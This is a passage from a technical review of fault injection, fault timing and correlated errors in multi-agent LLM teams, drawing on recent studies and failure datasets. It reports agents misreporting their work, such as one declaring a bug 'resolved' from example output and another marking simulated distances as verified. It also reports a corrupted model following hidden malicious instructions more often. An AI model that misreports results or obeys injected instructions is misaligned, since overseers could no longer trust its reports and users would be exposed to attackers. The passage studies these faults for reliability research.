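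Luo and colleagues also looked at the cases that a doctor got right at baseline and under each behaviour alone. When two behaviours were combined, 35% to 44% of these cases went wrong if the pair included fabrication, and 11% to 16% if it did not, although the pairs without fabrication had little or no extra effect by Luo and colleagues' ratio. Some of the reversals are probably chance, because each doctor saw each case only once per condition. Repeated runs would help separate true interactions from ordinary variation.

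Estimating how faults interact also requires injecting each fault at the same rate alone and in combination. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, the single-fault conditions remove evidence with probability 0.65, assign work to the least capable agent with probability 0.75 and stall an action with probability 0.30. The mixed condition multiplies each rate by 0.55, giving about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.17. Subtracting the single-fault losses from the mixed loss would therefore confuse the effect of combining faults with the effect of making each one rarer.

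Fifteen fault types form 105 pairs, and varying which agents carry the faults adds more runs, so a tester has to choose which combinations to run.

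## When faults start and how long they last

In most of the experiments so far, a faulty agent was faulty from its first message to its last. That suits a wrong instruction in an agent's profile, which stays until somebody corrects it, better than a server timeout, which may be over by the next attempt. Engineers distinguish permanent faults from transient ones, which soon clear by themselves, and intermittent ones, which come and go.

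In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to base a test on how often each kind of fault occurs. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to the servers that run their tools. The researchers tested faulty tools rather than faulty agents, with only one agent per run, so applying their method to a team requires some extra assumptions.

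### Fault frequencies from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 and took up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o labelled each thread with the kind of failure, such as an error message, a wrong result or no reply at all, and with how persistent it was. Both labels were clear in 13,824 threads.

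| Persistence | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 12,616 | 91.3% |
| Intermittent | 1,104 | 8.0% |
| Transient | 104 | 0.75% |

The test draws each combination of failure and persistence with a probability equal to its share of the threads. For example, permanent error messages account for 9,075 of the 13,824 threads, so the test draws that combination with a probability of 65.6%.

These frequencies cover only reported failures and may differ a lot from the frequencies among all failures. A developer who gets a timeout once and a normal reply the second time has little reason to file a bug report. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the result a stress profile. The true share of transient faults could be many times 0.75%, and counting more bug reports wouldn't reveal it.

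### Three schedules, one result

Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools. It draws a fault at the agent's first tool call, and the fault's persistence determines what happens next:

- A permanent fault hits that call and every later one.
- A transient fault hits one call and then clears.
- An intermittent fault stays in place for 4.3 calls on average and hits each of them with a probability of 2% to 10%, depending on the kind of failure.

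Most intermittent faults therefore affect no tool calls. For the most common kind, an intermittent error message, the expected number of affected calls is 0.022 × 4.3 ≈ 0.10. The runs were also short, with a median of two tool calls.

The experiment had 450 runs with faults, using two open-weight models, three agent frameworks and 25 tasks. A judge model scored each result from 0 to 10, and the average fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Of the 1,905 faults that occurred, 1,896 were permanent, six intermittent and three transient. Iannillo and colleagues say that nine events are too few to characterise intermittent and transient faults, so the study has a clear result only for permanent faults.

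Even that result covers only one start time, because nearly all the permanent faults began at the first tool call. In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, most faults began later, while agents were planning or carrying out the work.

Runs with at least one fault scored 2.72 on average, compared with 8.15 for the same runs without faults, but additional faults did not lower the score further. One reason is that a permanent fault does its damage from the start. Another is that an agent that keeps working after a permanent fault meets more faulty calls, so the number of faults partly measures how long the agent continued. Runs in which a tool silently returned wrong results had 7.5 faults on average, compared with 4.2 when it returned error messages.

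Iannillo and colleagues also found that agents treated every failure as if it might be temporary. In the reasoning they examined, no agent worked out that a fault was permanent. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run 12 times. Retrying wastes effort on a permanent fault but is often the right response to a temporary one. A test in which 91% of faults are permanent therefore penalises agents for retrying, and an agent that does badly on it might do well where most faults clear quickly.

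### From faulty tools to faulty agents

A tester could apply this method to a team by replacing tool calls with rounds and using the schedule to set the rounds in which an agent is faulty. The simplest version assumes that agents have the same mix of faults as tools, which is unlikely. Error messages make up 71% of the draws in the MCP profile, but an agent that is wrong seldom reports the error. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent may make a mistake on one attempt and not on the next. The tester would have to work out how persistent agents' faults are from records of agents rather than bug reports about servers.

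The method also assumes that a fault ends when the injection ends. This is reasonable for a server that returns a wrong price once and the right one a minute later. But an agent keeps its earlier messages in its context and may keep relying on a false statement after the injection has stopped. Another agent may also correct it while the injection is still running. A tester should therefore record both when the injection stopped and when the agent's output became correct again.

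With several agents, the tester also has to decide whether their faults start independently.

### The stage at which a message goes missing

The harm from a brief fault depends on what the team still has to do when it occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied this for messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks with and without faults, keeping the task, workflow and model the same, and injected faults at three stages:

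1. The request tells a worker agent what to do.
2. The observation brings back a result from a tool or the environment.
3. The evidence handoff passes the worker's findings to an agent that checks them or decides.

They did not test losing the message that first assigns the task, because without it the team may not start. They compared the three stages using only cases in which the team succeeded when there was no fault, and in which the fault took effect at every stage when it was introduced. The table shows how often teams running on DeepSeek V4 Flash still succeeded at administrative web tasks after losing a message.

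| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Losing an observation did limited damage because the worker could often look again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation. In 82 of them, the team later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. The worker had finished using its tools by the time of the evidence handoff, so information lost in the handoff was not fetched again.

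The "flat" workflow in this study is a chain with one extra link, which carries a copy of the worker's findings directly to the final agent. The injector did not interfere with that link, so the 94.4% applies to a fault that blocks one of two routes. It is weak evidence about a faulty worker, which would send the same wrong findings along both routes.

The stage at which a fault occurs matters mainly because it determines whether the team can still get the lost information from somewhere else, so later faults aren't always worse. On tasks from a discussion forum, a software-engineering benchmark and a simulated company, no team succeeded after losing a request or an observation, but flat teams still succeeded in 43% to 100% of cases after losing the evidence handoff, depending on the task and model.

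Zhou and colleagues also show that a safeguard that works against a brief fault can fail when the fault persists. They gave sequential teams a mechanism that checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is wrong. When the fault corrupted only the original handoff, all 18 runs with the mechanism succeeded, compared with none of 18 without it. When the same fault also corrupted the replacement deliveries, no runs succeeded with or without the mechanism.

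A tester who schedules a late fault should check that it happened. In the main experiment, 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults never took effect because the run ended before the relevant message. Counting such runs as faulty would make the team look more robust than it is. Excluding them leaves only runs that lasted long enough to reach the fault, so the fault-free comparison should be limited to the same cases.

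### Rates per call and permanent faults

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta varied how often tools fail instead of how long they stay broken. He defined four levels of fault intensity, from 0 to 0.3, but ran only 0 and 0.2, so the results can't show whether damage accelerates as faults become more common. Each agent worked alone, using one of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. At level 0.2, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of a fault, regardless of what happened to the previous call. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. These high recovery rates are unsurprising because a second attempt had an 82.5% chance of avoiding a fault. Longer tasks are also affected more often at the same intensity, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes of its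 own six intensities, from 0 to 0.5.

Corrupted model weights are an example of a permanent fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues left two flipped bits in the model for the whole run, but the errors often came and went. When agents running on Qwen3.6-27B produced a malformed tool call, they still completed the task in 24% of cases, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and correcting the call. They never recovered once they got stuck repeating a single word fragment, partly because the benchmark then ended the run. On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output became 51% longer. One corrupted copy of the model followed malicious instructions hidden in its input in 43% of cases, up from 31%, while completing its users' tasks about as often as before. A permanent fault can therefore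 look intermittent, and an agent that sends a few correct messages may still be faulty.

### Two agents with the same average

A two-state model can represent faults of any duration. In each round, a healthy agent turns faulty with probability a, and a faulty agent recovers with probability b.

Let π be the share of rounds in which the agent is faulty in the long run. Over many rounds, the agent must turn faulty as often as it recovers, so

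(1 − π) × a = π × b, which gives π = a / (a + b).

A faulty agent recovers with probability b in each round, so a fault lasts 1/b rounds on average. A healthy agent turns faulty with probability a in each round, so it stays healthy for n rounds with probability (1 − a)^n, and the probability that it turns faulty within n rounds is 1 − (1 − a)^n.

Faults are permanent if b is 0 and last one round if b is 1. If a + b = 1, an agent's chance of being faulty is the same whether or not it was faulty in the previous round. *ReliabilityBench* treats faults in tool calls this way.

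The table compares an agent that has frequent short episodes with one that has rare long ones. The last four rows are for runs of 20 rounds in which every agent starts healthy and agents turn faulty independently.

| | Short episodes | Long episodes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.005, 0.045 |
| Long-run faulty share | 10% | 10% |
| Mean length of an episode | 2.2 rounds | 22 rounds |
| Agent turns faulty within 20 rounds | 64% | 10% |
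| Average share of the 20 rounds that are faulty | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Average faulty rounds in runs with a fault | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Two or more agents in a team of five turn faulty | 94% | 7% |

Both agents could correctly be reported as "faulty 10% of the time", but the first turns faulty in most runs and usually recovers quickly. The second has no faults in nine runs out of ten, and once it turns faulty, it often stays faulty until the end of the run.

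Some of the difference comes from starting the agents healthy, because 20 rounds is too short for the second agent to reach its long-run average. If each agent instead starts in its long-run state, with a 10% chance of being faulty in round one, both have an expected two faulty rounds out of 20. The faults are still spread very differently across runs. With short episodes, 66% of runs contain a fault and those runs average three faulty rounds, compared with 18% of runs and an average of 11 faulty rounds with long episodes.

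The two agents have the same average fault rate, but which one does more harm depends on how much damage the team can repair. If a single faulty round ruins the task, the agent with short episodes ruins 64% of runs and the agent with long episodes ruins 10%. If the team can repair the damage from an episode of up to five rounds but not from a longer one, the agent with short episodes ruins about 3% of runs and the agent with long episodes ruins about 6%.

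Timing also affects how many agents turn faulty during a run. Over 20 rounds, two or more of five agents turn faulty at some point in 94% of runs with short episodes and 7% with long ones, so errors from successive faults are much more likely to build up with short episodes. The long-run chance that two or more agents are faulty in the same round is 8.1% for both patterns, as in the earlier five-agent example.

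A tester therefore has to choose the mean length of an episode as well as the average rate. If the intended faulty share is π and the mean length is D rounds, the settings are

b = 1 / D and a = π / (D × (1 − π)).

The specification also has to include the starting state and the length of the run. Fixing the faulty rounds in advance helps when comparing two teams. In the MCP experiment, one framework had 8.6 faults per run and another had 1.8, partly because the first called its tools more often. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* avoids one version of this problem by tying random draws to fixed keys, so that extra calls by one system don't shift the schedule of faults.

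### Where the episode length could come from

Iannillo and colleagues had the same gap in their data. They designed their intermittent faults for a two-state schedule, but bug reports rarely include the number of calls a burst of failures lasted. They could therefore estimate only the ratio of the schedule's two probabilities from the reports, and they set the recovery probability to 0.3 by hand. The ratio is questionable too. For delayed responses, they used the share of recurring faults that were intermittent, 51 / (51 + 157) = 25%, as the share of calls on which an intermittent fault should occur. But even if a quarter of faulty tools fail intermittently, we don't know how often each of those tools fails. The released injector also doesn't follow the planned schedule, which is one reason so few intermittent faults occurred.

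*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI service outages, counts 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and 24 hours at 17 model providers from January 2025 to October 2026. They total 2,586.5 hours, an average of more than three hours each. For a team that finishes its task in 20 minutes, an outage that long is effectively permanent. The count leaves out disruptions of less than an hour, which are the most likely to start and end within a run. Outages also usually make an agent stop working, so their durations are weak evidence of how long an agent might keep sending wrong answers.

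A closer example is a fault that sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, which made the responses worse. It lasted from 5 August to 4 September 2025, according to Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing was "sticky", it affected some users much more severely than others. Injecting bad responses into a random 0.8% of an agent's requests would match the initial average but not this clustering. A two-state model with small, constant values of a and b could reproduce the clustering but not the rise from 0.8% to 16%, so a test of that incident would also have to increase a over time.

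## How many faults appear in failures nobody provoked

Testers can use fault injection to measure how well a team copes with two faulty agents, but they need records of runs without injected faults to learn how often two agents go wrong in ordinary use. Most of the published records cover only failed runs. Wang and colleagues traced 95 such failures to their origins and found a second, causally independent fault in 34 of them.

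### Two collections and their labels

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 teams. Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five specialised agents, supplied 58 of the runs. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the other 126 teams, one for each question. The questions came from two benchmarks of real-world research tasks, GAIA and AssistantBench.

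For every run, human experts named one responsible agent, the step at which it made the decisive mistake, and the reason. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

This definition leaves out later faults. Suppose one agent misreads the question at step 3 and another independently gets a calculation wrong at step 12. The definition assumes that correcting step 3 would also fix step 12, so the label names only the first agent. Zhang and colleagues write that several agents made mistakes in many of their runs, and that the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several valid explanations, which point to different steps and agents.

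*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the other collection, 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks. The runs are labelled with MAST, a list of 14 failure modes such as repeating a step or checking a result incorrectly. OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels apply to the whole run and don't name an agent.

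A run with only one fault can have several MAST labels. One wrong decision may lead an agent to repeat a step, act against its own reasoning and skip a check. When Wang and colleagues applied the MAST list to their 95 failures, they assigned an average of 2.9 labels per run, although most runs had only one recorded fault.

The MAST percentages published by Cemri and colleagues are evidently shares of all labels, not of all runs, because the 14 percentages add up to 100. They give 15.7% for step repetition. In the 95 failures, 33 runs (35%) had that label.

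### Tracing a fault from origin to failure

Wang and colleagues took 88 of their runs from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. A language model read each run in full and filled in a record, following a written protocol. The record covers:

- the origin, meaning the step at which the fault entered and what kind of event it was;
- the propagation, or how the wrong state travelled from there to the visible symptom;
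- the detection, including any evidence in the run that contradicted the error;
- the response, if there was one;
- the consequence for the task.

The most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information (40 runs). In 25 runs, an agent invented something, such as a fact, a lookup result or a check it never ran. In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed.

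Of the 34 second faults, 26 were ordinary and eight were in the harness, the software around the agents. The other 61 runs (64%) had one recorded fault that led to the failure. Single-fault tests therefore resemble most of these failures, but more than a third had a second cause.

The count leaves out faults that the team repaired. In 11 of the Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure later than the step that human experts had marked as decisive. In most of these, the marked step was a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different fault caused the failure. Each of those runs had at least two faults, even if only one did lasting damage.

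All these numbers depend on the language model's annotations. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators check the records, but they compared the origins with the experts' decisive steps. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the Who&When runs. Judging whether a second fault was causally independent of the first is probably harder, and no such comparison exists for that judgement. Wang and colleagues also selected runs by annotation batch rather than at random, so the usual margin of error, about ten percentage points either way for 34 out of 95, understates the uncertainty. The CaptainAgent teams, which make up 59 of the 95 runs, used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and teams built on current models may fail in other ways.

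### A second fault need not mean a second faulty agent

The 26 runs with a second ordinary fault should not be counted as runs with two faulty agents (f = 2). The same agent can make two unrelated mistakes, and a single mistake does not by itself make an agent faulty in the sense used here.

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the record gives the step at which the main fault began but has no field for the agent at fault. Exactly one agent acts at each step in Who&When, so the log shows which agent that was. If the record also gives the step for the second fault, the same check would show how often the two faults came from different agents, but Wang and colleagues don't report that count. The agent named in the original Who&When label can't be used instead, because it is the one that acted at the decisive step, which is more than one step away from the origin in 41% of the runs.

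Even with a complete log, the number of faulty agents can depend on interpretation. In one run from the MAST collection, a team called HyperAgent had to fix a bug in a plotting library. The executor, the agent that runs code, started a test that needed somebody to operate a window by hand. It then reported that the problem "has been resolved", and added that the output shown was just an example. The planner thanked it for the test results and ended the task. Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure in this handoff, where the planner treated example output as evidence. The MAST labels for the same run describe the behaviour of the executor and of a third agent, the navigator. Depending on the interpretation, one, two or three agents were at fault.

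### When the faults began

In the Who&When runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through, or around the fourth round of a 20-round run. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, and at most 126 steps later. In 37 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues place the origin before the step that experts had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind that step.

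Most injection experiments make an agent faulty from its first message, slightly earlier than the typical natural fault. Only 13 of the 95 faults entered while the team was still receiving its task. Ten of those were coordination faults in CaptainAgent teams, whose manager passed on a garbled question or a different one.

Testers should use a figure such as 0.18 with care, because a fault can change the length of the run it is measured against. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 10 of a job that should take 20 steps, then spends another 80 steps waiting for a reply. The fault began halfway through the planned work but about a tenth of the way through the actual run. To schedule realistic faults, testers would do better to record what the team was doing when the fault began, or to divide the step at which it began by the length of a successful run of the same task.

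### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already in the log when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

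The totals depend heavily on whether ignoring such evidence counts as another fault. The figure of 34 includes only causally independent faults. If ignoring contradicting evidence also counted as a fault, as a disabled check did in the blind-trust experiment, at least 60 of the 95 runs would have more than one.

Teams ignored contradicting evidence 88% of the time in these 68 runs, but that rate can't be generalized to all runs because the collection contains only failures. When a team notices the evidence and corrects itself, the run often succeeds and is therefore left out. The same limit applies to the finding that none of the 34 responses to a problem fully removed the wrong state, since a response that did so would probably have saved the run.

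### Failures caused by a content filter

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the same ending while annotating the Magentic-One runs. The lead agent asked its model to update the team's progress notes, but the provider's content filter, which blocks requests it classifies as harmful, rejected the request with an error. The script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

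A text search of the whole Who&When collection found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 others. This count doesn't depend on the language model's annotations. In 25 of the 26 runs, the script supplied the final answer. In the original labels, the lead agent is at fault in four of those 25 failures and another agent, mostly the one that browses the web, in the other 21.

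An agent may well have made a mistake earlier in some of these runs. But using the labels to estimate how often a web-browsing agent is faulty would give too high a number and miss a fault that occurs even when f is zero. Sixteen of the 29 Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues annotated ended with such an answer, yet only eight of the 95 records list a harness fault as the second fault. The annotator presumably judged that the other runs were already bound to fail, so the count of multiple faults also depends on what would have happened without the crash.

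### Why failed runs can't supply fault rates

Runs with several faulty agents fail more often than runs with one or none, so they are overrepresented among failures. The five-agent team from the running example shows by how much. For any number k of faulty agents,

P(f = k | failure) = P(f = k) × P(failure | f = k) / P(failure).

The table multiplies how often each fault count occurs by how often the team then fails.

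| Faulty agents | Share of all runs | Chance of failure | Failures, as a share of all runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 10% | 5.9% | 35% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 20% | 6.6% | 39% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 50% | 3.6% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 80% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | – | 16.8% | 100% |

Two or more agents are faulty in 8.1% of all runs but in (3.6 + 0.7) / 16.8 = 26% of failed runs. A tester who took the fault rate from failures would overestimate it by a factor of three. (The 26 out of 95 runs above happen to give a similar percentage, but the numbers in the example are invented.)

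The tester cannot work backwards from the 26% to how often two or more agents are faulty without knowing how often such runs fail. In the example, 4.3% of all runs have two or more faulty agents and fail. That would happen if two or more agents were faulty in 8.1% of runs and the team failed in 53% of those runs, but also if they were faulty in 20% of runs and the team failed in 22% of those. The failed runs could look the same in both cases, even though the second team has several faulty agents more often and copes with them better.

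Knowing the overall failure rate narrows the range, but often not by much. If a share x of failed runs has several faulty agents and the team fails in a share F of all runs, the share of all runs with several faulty agents lies between

F × x and F × x + (1 − F).

The lower limit assumes that no successful run had several faulty agents, and the upper limit assumes that every successful run did. For the example, the limits are 4% and 88%. They are much closer when nearly every run fails. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes 600 runs of three agent systems on web tasks, of which 536 failed. The paper excluded the other 64 before annotation. If, say, 30% of the failures had several faults, the share for all 600 runs would be between 27% and 37%. Such a high failure rate makes the fault rate easier to estimate, but hardly anyone would deploy a team that fails nine times in ten.

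### What successful runs add

With labels for both groups, the calculation is simple:

rate in all runs = F × rate in failed runs + (1 − F) × rate in successful runs.

In the example, two or more agents are faulty in 4.6% of successful runs, which gives the expected overall rate of 0.168 × 0.258 + 0.832 × 0.046 = 0.081. Almost half of the runs with two or more faulty agents succeed, so a collection of failures omits them.

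The most useful 2026 dataset for this purpose comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues' *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 debates between agents, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They labelled the errors in 500 of the successful debates, using instructions that left out how the debate had ended, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
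|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appeared in a third of the failed debates, but they were just as common in the successful ones, so finding one in a failure doesn't show that it caused the failure. The wrong framing appeared in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes. With a failure rate of 49%, it would occur in 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.51 × 0.08 = 33% of all debates, a little over half the rate among failures. This is a rough estimate, because the labelled debates all had several rounds and the successful ones came from six of the eight sets of questions.

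Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes. That fits the injection experiments in which a repair stage kept the team from failing, but it is partly true by definition. A debate that never recovers from a wrong answer ends with a wrong answer, so some of these labels nearly restate the outcome. The labels also describe the whole debate rather than each agent, so they don't show how many agents were faulty.

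Other recent datasets include successful runs but select them in ways that distort the rate. AFTraj-2K, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, has 1,162 successful and 1,114 failed runs of agent teams. Its compilers kept a successful run only if its steps were coherent, which tends to remove runs in which a team recovered from a fault. They also created some of the failures by injecting faults. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) covers 2,790 runs but doesn't count a mistake as an error if the agent recovered from it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies recovery, with 1,403 error events in 1,259 runs, but the runs are of agents that browse the web and use desktop software, not teams.

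The MAST collection may offer the quickest way to a better estimate. In 942 of its 1,642 runs, humans checked whether the team had completed its task, and with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%, many of those runs must have succeeded. Someone would still have to review them without knowing the outcome and record which agent each fault came from and when it began and ended.

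## Agents that fail together

The five-agent example assumed that agents become faulty independently. Real agents often don't, because they have so much in common. Several agents can end up faulty in the same run in at least four ways:

- They run on the same model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh any gain from combining their answers.
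- They have the same instructions. If a developer copies an ambiguous line into every agent's prompt, every agent may misread it.
- They use the same inputs or services, such as a search tool that returns an outdated document to everyone.
- They read each other's messages, so one agent's error becomes another agent's starting point.

A fault in a shared model, prompt or input is a common cause that affects several agents at once. Faults that spread through messages take longer, because they pass from one agent to the next. A bad document that several agents read is strictly a single fault outside the agents, so the number of faulty agents, f, is zero, but the team still has to cope with several members going wrong together.

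### Different models with the same wrong answers

A team can run each agent on a different model, but how much this helps depends on how different the models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the study counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

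| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often than random choice among the wrong answers would predict. This held for all pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm. However, people who write multiple-choice questions include wrong answers that look right, so even two models with nothing in common would tend to agree more often than random choice predicts.

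Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. But an average pair that shared neither still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors, so changing supplier removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for company and architecture. If that trend has continued, a mixed team of today's best models may be less diverse than it looks.

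In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. For an average pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes both models deviate in the same direction.

Shared errors also make it harder for agents to check each other's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer agent could approve another agent's bug for the same reason.

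These figures don't measure how often two agents go wrong together. Two models could pick the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors and still have very few joint errors. The 60% matters once agents do fail together, because in a vote among five, three wrong agents outvote two right ones only if all three give the same wrong answer.

### Correlation within a team

To describe how often agents go wrong together, let p be the probability that an agent is faulty and ρ the correlation between any two agents:

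ρ = (P(both faulty) − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

If p is 0.10 and the agents are independent, both members of a pair are faulty in 1% of runs. If ρ is 0.3, this rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. So if one agent in the pair is faulty, the chance that the other is faulty too is 37% instead of 10%.

Recent measurements of ρ in teams differ widely. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between agents' errors when the agents estimate quantities, such as populations, to the nearest order of magnitude. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of −0.01 to +0.03 on the same kind of task.

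The two results are compatible because the second study measured each agent's error relative to the team's average error on the same question. Some questions mislead every copy of a model, but on any one question the copies' answers scatter independently around the shared mistake. Averaging the answers removes the scatter but not the mistake, so teams of 30 had a median error only 1.0% to 2.1% smaller than a single agent's, depending on the dataset. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 57% to 85%.

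Running one task a hundred times could thus lead a tester to conclude that the agents are independent, while running a hundred tasks once each could suggest that they nearly always fail together. The second set-up is more relevant for a team that will meet many different tasks. Neither figure can be used directly in a model of faulty agents, because both describe the size of errors in numerical estimates rather than whether an agent is faulty.

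Communication can add to the dependence. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same panels of agents with and without messages between them on five benchmarks. When agents answered GSM8K's mathematics problems separately, panels were right more often than the winning answer's share of the votes suggested, because wrong agents tended to give different wrong answers. When agents communicated in a chain on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, panels were right less often than the vote share suggested. Communication alone doesn't explain the gap between these two results, because the questions also differed.

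*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to convert correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Five agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 have an effective size of 2.3 independent agents, and adding more agents with the same correlation cannot raise that above 3.3. But the paper estimates ρ from how often two agents give the same answer after communicating, whether or not the answer is right, so five agents that are always right would have a correlation of 1 and an effective size of 1. To estimate how faults coincide, a tester has to count how often agents fail together.

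Small studies can also make agents look more independent than they are. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three agents voted on the hazard codes of chemical substances, and the vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single agent failed. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the failures were concentrated in a few of the seven substances. One model failed on one substance and another on three, so by chance alone their failures would fall on different substances with probability 4/7. The one failed vote occurred because a server error removed one agent and one of the remaining two left out a code.

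### A fault probability that varies between runs

One simple way to model questions that mislead every agent is to give each run its own fault probability, low in most runs and high in a few. Within a run, each agent becomes faulty independently with that probability. If the probability follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, the number of faulty agents per run follows a beta-binomial distribution.

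Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the conversion from the mean p and the correlation ρ:

α = p × (1 − ρ) / ρ and β = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / ρ.

For five agents with p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.3, the calculation has four steps.

1. The shape parameters are α = 0.10 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 0.233 and β = 0.90 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.1. The average fault probability is still 0.10, but in about half of all runs it is below 0.02.
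2. The chance that no agent is faulty is a product of five terms, one per agent. The first is β / (α + β), and each later term adds 1 to the top and the bottom. This gives 0.900 × 0.930 × 0.946 × 0.956 × 0.963 = 0.729. The terms rise because each sound agent makes it more likely that the run is a good one.
3. To get from k faulty agents to k + 1, multiply by (N − k) / (k + 1) × (α + k) / (β + N − k − 1). From zero to one, that is 5 × 0.233 / 6.1 = 0.191, so exactly one agent is faulty with probability 0.729 × 0.191 = 0.139. Repeating the step gives 0.067, 0.037, 0.019 and 0.008 for two to five.
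4. Adding the last three gives a faulty majority in 6.4% of runs. Two or more agents are faulty in 13.1% of runs and at least one in 27.1%, so 48% of the runs with any faulty agent have several (0.131 / 0.271).

The table compares these results with those for independent agents and for a cruder model from *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). In that model, all agents share one state, faulty or not, with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. All three columns have the same mean, and the last two also have the same correlation.

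| Faulty agents | Independent | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | Shared state, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 72.9% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.9% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Majority (3 or more) | 0.9% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Two or more, among runs with any | 20% | 48% | 27% |

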